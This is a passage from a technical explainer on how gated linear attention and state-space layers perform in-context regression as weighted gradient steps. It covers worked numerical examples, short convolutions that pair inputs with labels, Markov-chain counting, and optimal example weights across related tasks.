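
| Example | $x$ | $y$ | Weight $\omega$ | $\omega x y$ | $\omega x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.40 | 3.20 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
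| Sum | | | 2.36 | 8.72 | 3.56 |

The slope that minimises the weighted loss is 8.72/3.56 = 2.45, compared with 16/7 = 2.29 under equal weights. The first two examples have slope 2 and the last two have slope 3, so the gate has moved the estimate towards the later examples. The shift is small because example 2 has the largest input, and squaring that input gives the example four times the influence of any other at equal weight.

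### What a fixed preconditioner costs

The layer forms the sum 8.72 and multiplies it by a fixed $P$ instead of dividing it by the prompt's own sum of squares, so it computes neither of these slopes.

This can hide the effect of the gate. Suppose $P$ is the best value for standard Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and one slope per prompt. For fixed weights in one dimension, that value is

$$P = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i}{(\sum_i \omega_i)^2 + 2\sum_i \omega_i^2}.$$

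With four equal weights this is 1/6, and the ungated layer's slope is 16/6 = 2.67. With the weights in the table it is 0.271, and the slope is 2.36. The gate raised the least-squares slope but lowered the slope that the layer uses. The ungated estimate was too high because the layer in effect divides by 6, while this prompt's sum of squares is 7. A single prediction therefore doesn't reliably show which examples a layer weights most heavily.

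Rescaling the inputs causes a larger error. If every input and label in the prompt doubles, the correct slope stays the same, but $\sum_i x_i y_i$ quadruples and the ungated estimate rises from 2.67 to 10.67. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) proved a general version of this for ungated linear attention in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. Even with noisy or nonlinear labels, their trained layer predicts about as well as the best linear fit when prompts are long. But it fails when the covariance of the inputs differs from that in training, because its $P$ is adapted to the training covariance. Training on prompts with many different covariances did not solve the problem, although larger nonlinear transformers were more robust.

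More examples don't remove the error either. The layer that Zhang and colleagues study divides its sum by the number of examples, so a long prompt doesn't inflate the result. Even so, some error remains because training adapted $P$ to prompts of a finite length $N$. For inputs with identity covariance, an infinitely long test prompt still leaves an expected squared error of

$$\Big(\frac{d+1}{N+d+1}\Big)^2$$

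times the error from always answering zero. With $d=5$ and $N=20$ this is about 5%.

Without the division, the prompt's length matters more. An ungated layer with $P$ tuned to 20 examples in five dimensions returns 1.54 times the true $\beta$ on average when given 40 examples. A constant gate below 1 limits this growth. In RetNet's fastest-decaying head, the weights add up to at most 31, however long the prompt.

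Other components can supply the missing division. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) constructs two layers of masked linear attention that compute the least-squares prediction in one dimension. The first layer subtracts the means. In the second, one head computes the covariance of inputs and labels, another computes the variance of the inputs, and layer normalisation divides the covariance by the variance. The construction needs some weights to be extremely large and others close to zero. A transformer trained with a penalty on weight size, and with the least-squares answer as its target, did use it. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) attributes softmax attention's lead over linear attention on a synthetic classification task partly to a learning rate that adapts to the context, and partly to the shape of softmax's similarity function.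 *Gated KalmaNet* presents a gated layer that solves a ridge regression for each input instead of using a fixed $P$.

Starting from zero is also a disadvantage when the tasks have something in common. If every slope lies near 10, a step from zero has to cover the whole distance to 10 in each prompt. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) shows that linear attention combined with an MLP can take its step from a learned starting point. The best such estimator comes close to the Bayes-optimal one if the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded.

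### A separate weight for every coordinate

With a vector gate, Theorem 1 takes the more general form

$$\hat\beta = P_q\,(X P_k \odot \Omega)^\top y.$$

Row $i$ of the $n \times d$ matrix $\Omega$ is the cumulative gate of example $i$, with one entry per key coordinate. If each row repeats a single number, the formula reduces to the scalar case. Otherwise, coordinate $c$ of $(XP_k\odot\Omega)^\top y$ is coordinate $c$ of a gradient step on a loss that weights the examples by column $c$ of $\Omega$. The layer thus computes one coordinate of the gradient step for each of $d$ differently weighted regressions, and $P_q$ combines the results.

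$P_k$ and $P_q$ no longer merge into a single preconditioner. The gate acts on the coordinates of $P_k^\top x_i$, so the choice of $P_k$ determines which directions of the input the layer can forget separately.

A vector gate can solve the duplicate-pair problem that the scalar gate could not, in which $(0,1)\to -1$ came between two copies of $(1,0)\to 2$. Let each token's gate be 0 in the coordinates where its input is nonzero and 1 elsewhere, and let the query token's gate be 1. The third token then erases only the first coordinate before adding its own pair, so the state is $(2,-1)$ and the prediction for $(3,1)$ is correctly 5. This works because the inputs lie along separate key coordinates. For inputs in general directions, overwriting one pair would damage others.

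Li and colleagues also describe a variant in which the value copies the label into several rows of the state, each with its own gates. Each row computes its own weighted step, and a linear readout combines the results with coefficients of either sign. For example, suppose two rows give an older and a newer example the weights $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$. Subtracting half the second row from the first gives $(1, 0.5)$, so the older example counts more, even though gates between 0 and 1 prevent an older example from outweighing a newer one within any single row.

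### Several layers take several steps

Stacking layers turns the labels into residuals. Each layer adds its output to the tokens it received, and with the block matrices this changes only the last coordinate. Li and colleagues reverse the sign of $P_q$, so each layer subtracts a prediction from the label. After $\ell$ layers, example $i$ holds

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = y_i - x_i^\top \beta_i^{(\ell)}$$

where its label used to be, and the query token holds $-x^\top\hat\beta^{(\ell)}$.

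The estimate $\beta_i$ has an index because every position has its own. The causal mask lets position $i$ use only examples up to $i$, so with scalar gates that are the same in every layer,

$$\beta_i^{(\ell)} = \beta_i^{(\ell-1)} + P_\ell \sum_{j \le i} (g_{j+1}\cdots g_i)\; r_j^{(\ell-1)} x_j.$$

This resembles a step of gradient descent on the examples seen so far, except that the residuals don't all come from the same current estimate. Each $r_j$ comes from position $j$'s own estimate, which no later example has influenced. The layers therefore run one trajectory per position, and each trajectory uses the residuals from earlier positions.

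The query's estimate follows

$$\hat\beta^{(\ell)} = (1-\alpha_\ell)\,\hat\beta^{(\ell-1)} + P_\ell \sum_{j=1}^{n} \omega_j\, r_j^{(\ell-1)} x_j, \qquad \alpha_\ell = x^\top P_\ell x.$$

The term $\alpha_\ell$ appears because the query token's last coordinate is no longer zero after the first layer. The token then writes its own provisional answer into the state and reads it back, which acts as weight decay. These two recursions are the content of Theorem 2. (The printed theorem also divides the query's step by the query token's gate. Direct unrolling doesn't produce that factor, which would contradict Theorem 1 in the one-layer case.)

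The running example shows the size of both effects. With $P_\ell = 0.2$ in two layers and a query of $x=1$, the query's estimate after one layer is 0.2 × 8.72 = 1.744. Gradient descent on the same weighted loss would then use a residual of 2 − 1.744 = 0.256 for the first example. In the layered model that residual is 1.6, because the estimate at position 1 uses only that position's own example and is 0.4. The discrepancies for the other examples mostly cancel this one, so replacing the residuals alone would change the second estimate only from 2.25 to 2.23. The self-written term has a larger effect, lowering the estimate to 1.88, while the weighted least-squares slope is 2.45.

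The decay also depends on the query. With the same $P_\ell$, $\alpha$ is 0.2 for $x=1$ and 0.8 for $x=2$, so a multi-layer prediction isn't linear in the query input. Both complications disappear if there is no gate, every position can use all the examples, and the sum leaves out the query token. Ahn and colleagues obtained ordinary steps of preconditioned gradient descent in that setting.

Theorem 2 assumes, for simplicity, that the gates depend only on $x_i$, which stays the same from layer to layer. In later layers the whole token also contains a residual, so a gate that depends on the whole token could in principle weight examples according to how badly the earlier layers fitted them.

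Li and colleagues trained one-, two- and three-layer models on prompts whose first half came from an unrelated task and second half from the query's task. Error fell with depth, as the theorem predicts. This is fairly weak evidence for the particular steps in the theorem, because almost any account of these models would predict the same.

### Fixed filters and equal weights

The idea that a recurrent layer weights its examples predates the analysis of gates. In *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024) studied a simplified H3 layer, in which a learned filter $f$ combines the products of keys and values. Example $i$ has the weight $\omega_i = f_{n+1-i}$, which depends on its distance from the query but not on the tokens' contents. They proved that the best such layer has the same loss as the best one-step weighted preconditioned gradient descent (WPGD).

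They also found that the weighting brings no benefit in the standard test, where the examples are independent and identically distributed given the task and the query. By symmetry, a filter of ones is then optimal, so H3 does no better than linear attention. For a fixed $P$, the loss is convex in the weights, and permuting the weights doesn't change it. Averaging any set of weights over all permutations makes them equal and, by convexity, can't increase the loss.

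Gating is therefore useful only when the examples in a prompt differ in relevance, or when there is some other reason to weight them unequally. The same paper reports two experiments in which H3 beat linear attention. In the first, the task drifted from the start of the prompt to the end. In the second, the task stayed fixed, but a single model had to predict at every prompt length up to 30, 50 or 80. An ungated layer has to use one $P$ for all those lengths, although the best value, $1/(n+d+1)$, depends on $n$. A filter can make the total weight grow more slowly than the number of examples, which probably explains at least part of H3's advantage in the second experiment.

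Earlier still, Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, looked for the gradient step in recurrent networks not designed as attention layers. They use "gated" in a different sense, since their networks multiply signals together at the input and the output, while the factor that scales the old state is a learned constant for each neuron. These multiplications are enough to reproduce linear attention exactly. The input gates form products of keys and values, neurons with a factor of 1 accumulate those products, and neurons with a factor of 0 hold the current query. The output gates then multiply the accumulated products by the query.

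Zucchet and colleagues trained such a network on prompts with 12 examples, with three-dimensional inputs and outputs. Its loss was 0.0945, against 0.0947 for one optimal gradient step. Because different algorithms can reach similar losses, they also expanded the network's computation as a polynomial. The terms that make up a gradient step had coefficients of about 0.068, compared with 0.0676 for the optimal step, and the remaining terms were negligible. In a companion experiment, a network with 100 recurrent neurons learned to imitate a linear attention layer. Only 14 of the neurons affected the output, and all had factors of 0 or 1. The network had therefore learned to keep past examples at full strength, which gives them the equal weights that the later H3 theorem identifies as optimal for such prompts.

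The basic construction needs on the order of $d^4$ parameters, while linear attention needs $3d^2$. Given enough parameters, older nonlinear recurrent networks did better than one gradient step on the regression task. The best was the gated recurrent unit (GRU), even though stacked GRU layers can't implement linear attention.

### The weight matrices come from the theorists

The main objection to the WPGD reading is that Li and colleagues set entries of $W_k$, $W_q$ and $W_v$ to zero by hand. Theorem 1 shows that a gated layer *can* perform a weighted gradient step, but training can make those entries nonzero, and the layer may then compute something else.

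For some layers, this freedom does not improve the prediction. If keys and values mix inputs with labels, the prediction also contains weighted sums of $x_i x_i^\top$ and of $y_i^2$. Flipping the signs of $\beta$ and the noise flips the signs of all the labels and the correct answer, but leaves these sums unchanged. When both signs are equally likely, the extra terms are uncorrelated with the answer and can only add error. Li and colleagues' 2024 result for H3 therefore requires only a symmetry condition on the data, with no restriction on the projection matrices. It also covers ungated linear attention.

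This argument requires the weights to stay the same when the labels change sign. That holds for a fixed filter and for a gate that depends only on $x_i$. But a gate that depends on the whole token, as in Mamba or GLA, can change when the labels do, and then the extra terms may carry information about the answer. Setting the zeros by hand is therefore a substantive assumption for those layers.

In *Gating is Weighting*, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints may not capture everything a practical gated layer can express. They list removing the constraints and adding MLPs between the layers as open problems. When they trained the attention weights without restriction on ten-dimensional Gaussian data, the losses of one-layer models still agreed with the theory, so the extra freedom gave no visible advantage in that setting. However, each reported loss was the lowest of ten training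 runs, so the results don't show that a typical run ends at the WPGD solution.

Another assumption of the prompt format is that each token holds both an input and its label, so a single write can multiply the two. In ordinary text, a question and its answer occupy different tokens.

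## What changes when inputs and labels are separate tokens

When each input and each label is a separate token, the layer's writes no longer contain the products $y_i x_i^\top$ that a gradient step needs. Both factors of the write $v_t k_t^\top$ come from token $t$, so the write depends only on $x_i$ at an input token and only on $y_i$ at a label token. No choice of projection matrices turns either write into $y_i x_i^\top$.

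A token-dependent gate only partly solves this. The gate at the token for $y_i$ multiplies what the layer wrote for $x_i$ one step earlier, which produces a product of the two. But the factor lies between 0 and 1, and a scalar gate also applies it to all older examples, so the layer can't combine the label with $x_i$ alone.

### How a short convolution forms the pair

The short convolution in Mamba and Mamba-2 solves the problem by mixing neighbouring tokens before the layer writes to its state. A filter of width $w$ replaces each coordinate of a token with a learned weighted sum of that coordinate over the last $w$ tokens. Keys, values and queries have separate filters, so a key can come from the previous token while the value comes from the current one.

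The earlier pairs $(1,0)\to 2$ and $(0,1)\to -1$ are now four tokens. Each token has two coordinates for an input and one for a label, and the unused ones are zero. Keys use the input coordinates and values use the label coordinate.

| Token | Value | Key without convolution | Write | Key from the previous token | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| input (1,0) | 0 | (1,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
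| label 2 | 2 | (0,0) | (0,0) | (1,0) | (2,0) |
| input (0,1) | 0 | (0,1) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| label −1 | −1 | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,1) | (0,−1) |

Without the convolution, the state and every prediction stay at zero. With a filter of width 2 and gates of 1, the state ends at $(2,-1)$, and the model correctly predicts 5 for a fifth token with the input $(3,1)$.

The gates still accumulate as before, but each later example now multiplies an earlier example's weight by two gates instead of one. With a constant gate of 0.97 per token, the weight shrinks to about 0.94 of its value with each later example. Mamba-2 computes its gate from the current token without the convolution, so in the first layer the gate at a label token depends on the label and not on the input paired with it.

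H3's shift matrix served a similar purpose before Mamba. Mamba-3 writes to its state in two parts, but this doesn't pair an input with its label, because each part takes its key and value from the same token.

### The filter has to span the delay

In practice a label may arrive several tokens after its input. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, worked out what such a delay costs. In their setting the label at step $s$ belongs to the input $K$ steps earlier:

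$$y_s = \beta^\top x_{s-K} + \text{noise}.$$

The model predicts the next label at every step, not only at the end of the prompt. Its score is the cumulative regret, the total excess of its expected squared error $\ell_t$ over that of the Bayes predictor, which makes the best possible use of everything seen so far:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T(F) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\ell_t(F) - \ell_t(\text{Bayes})\big).$$

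If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the average excess error does not approach zero as the sequence gets longer. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average excess error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a sequence 100 times as long cuts it by a factor of ten.

For one-layer state-space models with fixed gates, the width of the filter decides between these two cases. With a width of at most $K$, regret grows linearly, whatever the size of the state. With a width of $K+1$ and at least as many state coordinates as the input has, it can grow like $\sqrt{T}$. (It doesn't grow more slowly because such a layer weights examples only by their age.)

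The proof of the linear case works by counting positions. At step $r$, a filter of width $w$ covers steps $r-w+1$ to $r$. Any label in that window belongs to an input from step $r-K$ or earlier, which is outside the window if $w \le K$. The layer can still multiply a recent label by a stored input when it reads the state, because the query vector comes from the current window. But it can do this for at most $w$ labels, and an estimate based on a bounded number of noisy labels can't keep improving.

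One layer of linear attention also has linear regret, at any width and context length, because it can't combine a label with its input even when it keeps all the old tokens. Two layers are enough. The first uses positional information to copy $x_{s-K}$ to the position of $y_s$, and the second adds up the products. However, attention of any fixed depth, with or without softmax, needs a stored history that grows at least like $\sqrt{T}$ to reach $\sqrt{T}$ regret. The state-space model needs only its state and the last $K$ token vectors, neither of which grows with $T$.

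Arda and colleagues then tested Mamba-2 and LLaMA-style transformers on a task outside the theorems, a bandit with 30 arms. The probability of a reward is unknown and depends on both the arm and a context number. The environment picks the arms at random, and the model only predicts whether the current arm will give a reward. Rewards arrive 16 steps late, without the arm or context that produced them, and each episode lasts 600 steps. A score of 0 means the model does no better than it would by ignoring the history, and 1 means it matches the Bayes predictor.

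One-layer transformers scored below 0.01. Mamba-2 scored near zero at every state size tested when its filter had width 16, and improved when the width reached 17. A small two-layer transformer scored near zero with a context of 16 tokens, 0.200 with 17 and 0.895 with 256. Among the models that scored at least 0.8, the smallest Mamba-2 stored 4,909 numbers, including parameters, and the smallest transformer stored 25,697, which is 5.2 times as many. If we count only what each model stores about the sequence, the totals are 1,072 and 16,384, a ratio of about 15. On a second bandit with a simpler reward rule, the ratio with parameters included was only 2.2, so the size of Mamba-2's advantage depends heavily on the task.

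These scores show what the models can do under favourable conditions. Each is the best of about 20 training runs, and Arda and colleagues set the starting weights to favour a delay of 16. For Mamba-2 they could do this only when the filter was at least 17 wide, so the jump at 17 partly coincides with this initialization. This matters most for two-layer Mamba-2, because two filters of width 16 can together reach back far enough. In a smaller Gaussian task with a delay of 4, two-layer models with fixed gates succeeded with a width of 3, though in at most 4 of the 20 runs per configuration. The failure of two-layer Mamba-2 at width 16 may therefore be a failure of training. The one-layer threshold is better supported, since the proof covers it for fixed gates.

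### Counting transitions in a Markov chain

Models can also learn to pair inputs with labels without hints. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained models on random Markov chains, where each token is both the label for the previous token and the input for the next prediction. In a first-order chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one. Each sequence has new transition probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the symbols so far.

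With two symbols and a uniform prior over the probabilities, the optimal estimate is a smoothed count:

$$P(\text{next} = j \mid \text{current} = i) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_{i0}+n_{i1}+2},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times that $j$ has followed $i$. The added constants keep the estimate away from 0 and 1 when there is little data.

These counts are an unrolled weighted sum. Let $a_s$ be the symbol at step $s$ and $e_{a_s}$ the vector with a 1 in that symbol's place and 0 elsewhere. A filter of width 2 can supply the previous symbol as the key and the current symbol as the value, which gives

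$$S_t = \sum_{s=2}^{t} (g_{s+1}\cdots g_t)\; e_{a_s} e_{a_{s-1}}^\top.$$

If all gates are 1, the entry in row $j$ and column $i$ is exactly $n_{ij}$. Reading the state with $e_{a_t}$ picks out the column for the current symbol, and later parts of the model add the constant and normalise. For the sequences 010101 and 000111, the states are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

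Both sequences end in 1, so the layer reads the second column. The estimated probability of another 1 is 1/4 for the first sequence and 3/4 for the second. With gates of 1 but no convolution, the layer could only count symbols. Each sequence has three 0s and three 1s, so it would give both the same prediction.

The gates must be close to 1 because the chain doesn't change within a sequence, so old transitions are as informative as new ones. With a constant gate of 0.9, no count could exceed 10, and the estimates would keep fluctuating however long the sequence was.

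Bondaschi and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer Mamba-2 with a filter of width 2 can represent the smoothed count exactly, for any finite number of symbols. The simplified model has no nonlinearities in the layer and replaces the final softmax with a plain normalisation. Their construction sets the decay rate $A$ to zero and the step size to 1, so the gate stays at 1 and each input is still written at full strength. Trained models ended up close to this construction. Their gates were near 1, the read suppressed counts of what followed symbols other than the current one, and the added constant converged to 1.

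In the experiments, a full one-layer Mamba-2 closely matched the optimal estimator. One-layer transformers failed, while two-layer transformers came close but matched it less precisely. The convolution explains this difference better than the recurrence does. When Bondaschi and colleagues added convolutions to the keys, queries and values of a transformer, one layer was enough. When they removed the convolution from Mamba, it needed two layers, and widening a single layer to 1,000 dimensions didn't help.

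For a chain whose next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols, the filter needed a width of $k+1$. The state has to grow much faster, because a binary chain has $2^k$ possible contexts, each with its own counts. Bondaschi and colleagues proved that a recurrent model of any depth needs a state whose size in bits grows in proportion to $2^k$ to stay close to the optimal estimator. A known three-layer transformer construction has a width that grows only linearly in $k$.

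Gates below 1 become useful when the chain's transition probabilities change. In a variant of the task, a special token marks where new probabilities take effect. The trained one-layer Mamba set its gate to 0 at that token and to 1 everywhere else, which erases the outdated counts.

The convolution also helps on real text, but much less in deeper models. Removing it from a Mamba-2 with 14.5 million parameters raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 27.55 to 30.68. In a 12-layer model with 110 million parameters, perplexity rose only from 21.38 to 21.46, perhaps because other layers can do the pairing instead.

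### A recurrent layer designed to take a gradient step

Tian, Sushma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in the Recurrent State*, built the pairing into a layer for in-context regression. Their layer, GRIL (Gradient-based Recurrent In-context Learner), reads the sequence $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$ through a window of three tokens that moves forward two tokens at a time. Each step therefore has access to $x_i$, $y_i$ and the next input $x_{i+1}$. In the hand-built version, the layer computes

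$$S_i = S_{i-1} + y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat y_{i+1} = \frac{\eta}{i}\, S_i\, x_{i+1},$$

where the labels can be vectors and $\eta$ is a step size. This is exactly one step of gradient descent from zero on the examples so far. The gate is 1, so all examples have equal weight. The number of parameters grows only with the square of the input dimension, as in linear attention.

Moving two tokens at a time keeps the window aligned with the examples. Suppose inputs and labels share one coordinate and the sequence is 1, 2, 3, 6, which contains the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), both with slope 2. The correct sum of products is $1\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 6 = 20$. A filter that moves one token at a time and multiplies neighbours also adds $2\cdot 3 = 6$, which pairs the first label with the second input. Such false pairs average out if the inputs are independent with mean zero, but they add noise. The four-token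 example avoided them by giving inputs and labels separate coordinates.

Tian and colleagues then trained the layer from random weights. Training could change the projections, the gates, the readout and a $3\times3$ matrix that determines which tokens in the window to multiply. The researchers fixed the window length and the two-token stride, so training did not have to find where each example begins. The trained layer reached a loss of 0.206, compared with 0.207 for the exact gradient step. Its parameters resembled the hand-built ones, so training had found the right product within each window.

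Removing the window raised the loss to 0.414, about the same as always predicting zero. Changing its length to one, two, four or five tokens raised the loss to 0.835, 0.668, 0.836 and 0.836. The construction needs three tokens, so the two shorter windows can't hold it, but the two longer ones can. Any of these layers could also have reached a lower loss by always predicting zero, so the sweep mainly shows how easily training fails.

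Plain Mamba models with up to four layers also had trouble with this task in the same experiments. They never got below 0.41, even though Mamba has a short convolution. An extra linear projection improved them, so their failure doesn't show that the architecture can't do the task. But having a convolution that can pair each input with its label doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to use it that way.

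GRIL can take further gradient steps if a second head stores the sum of $x_i x_i^\top$ and more layers follow. With four trained layers, the loss fell to 0.092. On ordinary text, which doesn't regularly alternate inputs and labels, the window moves one token at a time and GRIL no longer matches gradient descent exactly. A GRIL language model with token-dependent gates reached a perplexity of 16.77 on Wikipedia text, compared with 15.77 for a Mamba-2 model of about the same size and training budget.

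## How to find the best weights, and which of them a gate can produce

When a write contains both an input and its label, the gates determine how much each pair counts in the prediction. In the standard test, all pairs come from one $\beta$ and should count equally, so gating can barely help. In *Gating is Weighting*, Li and colleagues therefore study prompts whose examples come from different but related tasks. They derive the best weights for these prompts and ask whether a gate can produce them.

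### Prompts with several related tasks

Each token again holds an input and its label, but example $i$ now has its own task vector $\beta_i$, so $y_i = \beta_i^\top x_i$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The query has the task vector $\beta$. All these vectors are jointly Gaussian, each with mean zero and identity covariance, and two sets of correlations describe how they relate:

$$R_{ij} = \tfrac1d\,\mathbb{E}[\beta_i^\top\beta_j], \qquad r_i = \tfrac1d\,\mathbb{E}[\beta_i^\top\beta].$$

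The vector $r$ measures relevance. An example from the query's task has $r_i = 1$, and an example from an unrelated task has $r_i = 0$. The matrix $R$ measures how much the examples overlap. If 20 examples of one task precede 20 examples of an unrelated one, $R$ consists of two $20\times20$ blocks of ones, with zeros elsewhere.

Each prompt has new task vectors, but $R$ and $r$ stay fixed throughout training. A layer can therefore learn that the second block is usually more relevant than the first, but it never has to infer which block is relevant in each prompt.

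### The best weights

Suppose the inputs have identity covariance and $P$ is the identity. The weighted gradient step then estimates $\beta$ as $\sum_i \omega_i\, y_i x_i$. Each product $y_i x_i$ is a noisy measurement of $\beta_i$. Its average over the inputs is $\beta_i$, and each coordinate has variance $d+\sigma^2+1$ around that average. Finding the best weights means finding the best linear combination of $n$ noisy, correlated measurements. The expected squared error is

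$$\mathcal{L}(\omega) = d+\sigma^2 - 2d\,\omega^\top r + d\,\omega^\top\big(R + (d+\sigma^2+1)I\big)\,\omega.$$

The term with $r$ rewards weight on relevant examples. The term with $R$ penalises weight on examples that repeat one another, and the last term penalises the noise that each example adds. Setting the gradient to zero gives Corollary 2 of the paper:

$$\omega^\star = \big(R + (d+\sigma^2+1)I\big)^{-1} r, \qquad \mathcal{L}^\star = d + \sigma^2 - d\; r^\top\big(R + (d+\sigma^2+1)I\big)^{-1} r.$$

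With a single shared task, every entry of $R$ and $r$ is 1, and the formula gives each example the weight $1/(n+d+\sigma^2+1)$. The weights are equal because the examples are interchangeable. Li and colleagues' 2024 paper on H3 models retrieval-augmented generation (adding retrieved documents to a prompt) by drawing each $x_i$ close to the query input $x$. Equal weights remain optimal there because every example is close to the query in the same way.

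If tasks differ, relevance alone doesn't settle the weights. Take uncorrelated tasks, and let task $k$ contribute $n_k$ examples with correlation $r_k$ to the query. Each of its examples should then have weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{r_k}{n_k + d + \sigma^2 + 1}.$$

Suppose $d=1$, there is no noise, and one example with $r=0.4$ precedes ten examples with $r=0.5$. The single example should have weight 0.133 and each of the ten only 0.042, even though their task is more relevant. Together, the ten have about three times the weight of the single example.

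The best weight can be negative even for an example whose task is positively correlated with the query's task. With $d=1$, one noiseless example per task, a correlation of 0.7 between the two tasks, and correlations $r=(0.1, 0.7)$ with the query's task, the best weights are about $(-0.02, 0.24)$. Most of what the first task shares with the second is absent from the query's task, so subtracting a little of the first example removes some of this irrelevant component from the weighted sum.

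### What the ungated layer loses

Ungated linear attention has to use equal weights and can tune only $P$. For identity covariance its lowest loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ATT}}^\star = d + \sigma^2 - \frac{d\,(\mathbf{1}^\top r)^2}{n(d+\sigma^2+1) + \mathbf{1}^\top R\,\mathbf{1}}.$$

With $R_+ = R + (d+\sigma^2+1)I$, its distance from the optimum is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ATT}}^\star - \mathcal{L}^\star = d\left(r^\top R_+^{-1} r - \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top r)^2}{\mathbf{1}^\top R_+ \mathbf{1}}\right).$$

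By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the entries of $\omega^\star$ are all equal.

In the smallest interesting case, $d=1$, there is no noise, and the prompt holds one example from each of two uncorrelated tasks, with $r=(0.2, 0.8)$. Then $R$ is the $2\times2$ identity and $R_+ = 3I$, so

$$\omega^\star = \tfrac13(0.2,\ 0.8) = (0.067,\ 0.267), \qquad \mathcal{L}^\star = 1 - \frac{0.04+0.64}{3} = 0.773.$$

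The newer example has four times the weight of the older one. Equal weights give a loss of $1 - 1/6 = 0.833$, which the best weights reduce by 0.06.

Much more error comes from the fixed $P$. One noiseless example determines a one-dimensional task exactly, as $y_i/x_i$. Computing both slopes this way and combining them as $0.2\beta_1 + 0.8\beta_2$ would give a loss of 0.32, the variance of $\beta$ given both slopes. In such short prompts, weighting the examples well removes only a small part of the avoidable error.

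The choice of weights matters more in longer prompts. Suppose two uncorrelated tasks have equally many examples and $r_1+r_2=1$. As the blocks grow, the noiseless loss per dimension approaches $1-r_1^2-r_2^2$ with the best weights, but it can't fall below 0.5 with equal weights. More examples average out the randomness in the inputs, but they can't correct for mixing the two tasks in the wrong proportion.

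### Inputs with a general covariance

If the inputs have covariance $\Sigma$, the best $P$ and the best weights depend on each other. Let $s_1,\dots,s_d$ be the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ and $M = \sigma^2 + \sum_j s_j$ the variance of a label. The weights affect the best $P$ through a single number,

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\omega^\top R\,\omega}{\omega^\top\omega},$$

which is large when the weight falls on examples with similar tasks. $P$ in turn affects the best weights through another number, $h$. Up to rescaling,

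$$P \propto \Big(I + \frac{\gamma}{M}\Sigma\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \omega \propto \big(I + h(\gamma)R\big)^{-1} r, \qquad h(\gamma) = \frac{\sum_j s_j^3/(M+\gamma s_j)^2}{\sum_j s_j^2(M+s_j)/(M+\gamma s_j)^2}.$$

A choice of $\gamma$ determines $h$, which determines the weights, which give a new value of $\gamma$. A solution is a fixed point, where the new value equals the old one. (Theorem 3 as printed also multiplies this $P$ by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ on each side. The paper's own derivation doesn't produce those factors, and without them the result for a single noiseless task agrees with the formula from Ahn and colleagues.)

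The parts of this result have different conditions. A fixed point always exists if at least one example's task is correlated with the query's, and it gives a stationary point of the loss. Theorem 4 adds that the fixed point is unique, and is the global minimum up to rescaling, if

$$(s_{\max}-s_{\min})(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min}) < M + s_{\min},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of $R$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It guarantees that repeating the loop from $\gamma$ to $\gamma$ contracts towards one value, but the minimum can be unique without it.

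The condition always holds in some important cases. The first factor is zero when the covariance is the identity. The second is zero when all examples share a single task, or when the tasks are uncorrelated and have equally many examples each. In this last case, the best weights are exactly proportional to $r$ for any noise level, dimension or $\Sigma$.

The condition is harder to meet when blocks differ in length, because for uncorrelated tasks the nonzero eigenvalues of $R$ are the block lengths. If $d=10$, half the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are 1 and half are 2, and there is no noise, the right-hand side is 16. Blocks of 10 and 20 examples then satisfy the condition, but blocks of 10 and 50 don't. The left-hand side can grow with prompt length while the right-hand side stays fixed, so the theorem is least likely to apply to long prompts with uneven blocks.

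### What a scalar gate can reach

Reversing the small example gives $r = (0.8, 0.2)$, so the older task is now the more relevant one. The best weights are $(0.267, 0.067)$, with the same loss of 0.773. But cumulative gates never decrease towards the query, so a scalar gate can't give the older example more weight than the newer one. The best it can do is weight them equally, which gives a loss of 0.833, the same as plain linear attention.

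Theorem 5 generalises this to $K$ tasks in consecutive blocks. With a scalar gate, it says, the lowest loss of the layer equals the lowest WPGD loss over weights that are constant within each block and satisfy

$$0 \le \omega_1 \le \omega_2 \le \dots \le \omega_K \le 1.$$

The upper limit of 1 costs nothing, because $P$ can supply any overall scale.

A scalar gate therefore reaches the unrestricted optimum if the optimal weights are in this order. The theorem's conditions for this are that the tasks in the prompt are uncorrelated with each other, the blocks have equal length, and the correlation with the query never decreases from one block to the next. The correlations also need to be non-negative, since no gate between 0 and 1 can give two blocks weights of opposite sign.

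Equal lengths matter here because, in the case with one older and ten newer examples, relevance increased towards the query but the best weight per example decreased. A scalar gate again does no better than equal weights, which give 0.763 instead of 0.738.

For uncorrelated blocks of equal length with non-negative correlations, when the optimal weights are out of order, the best weights a scalar gate can reach are proportional to the non-decreasing sequence closest to $r$ in squared distance. If $r=(0.3, 0.1, 0.6)$, the first two entries are out of order, and averaging them gives $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$. The gate can still favour the third task correctly and loses only the distinction between the first two.

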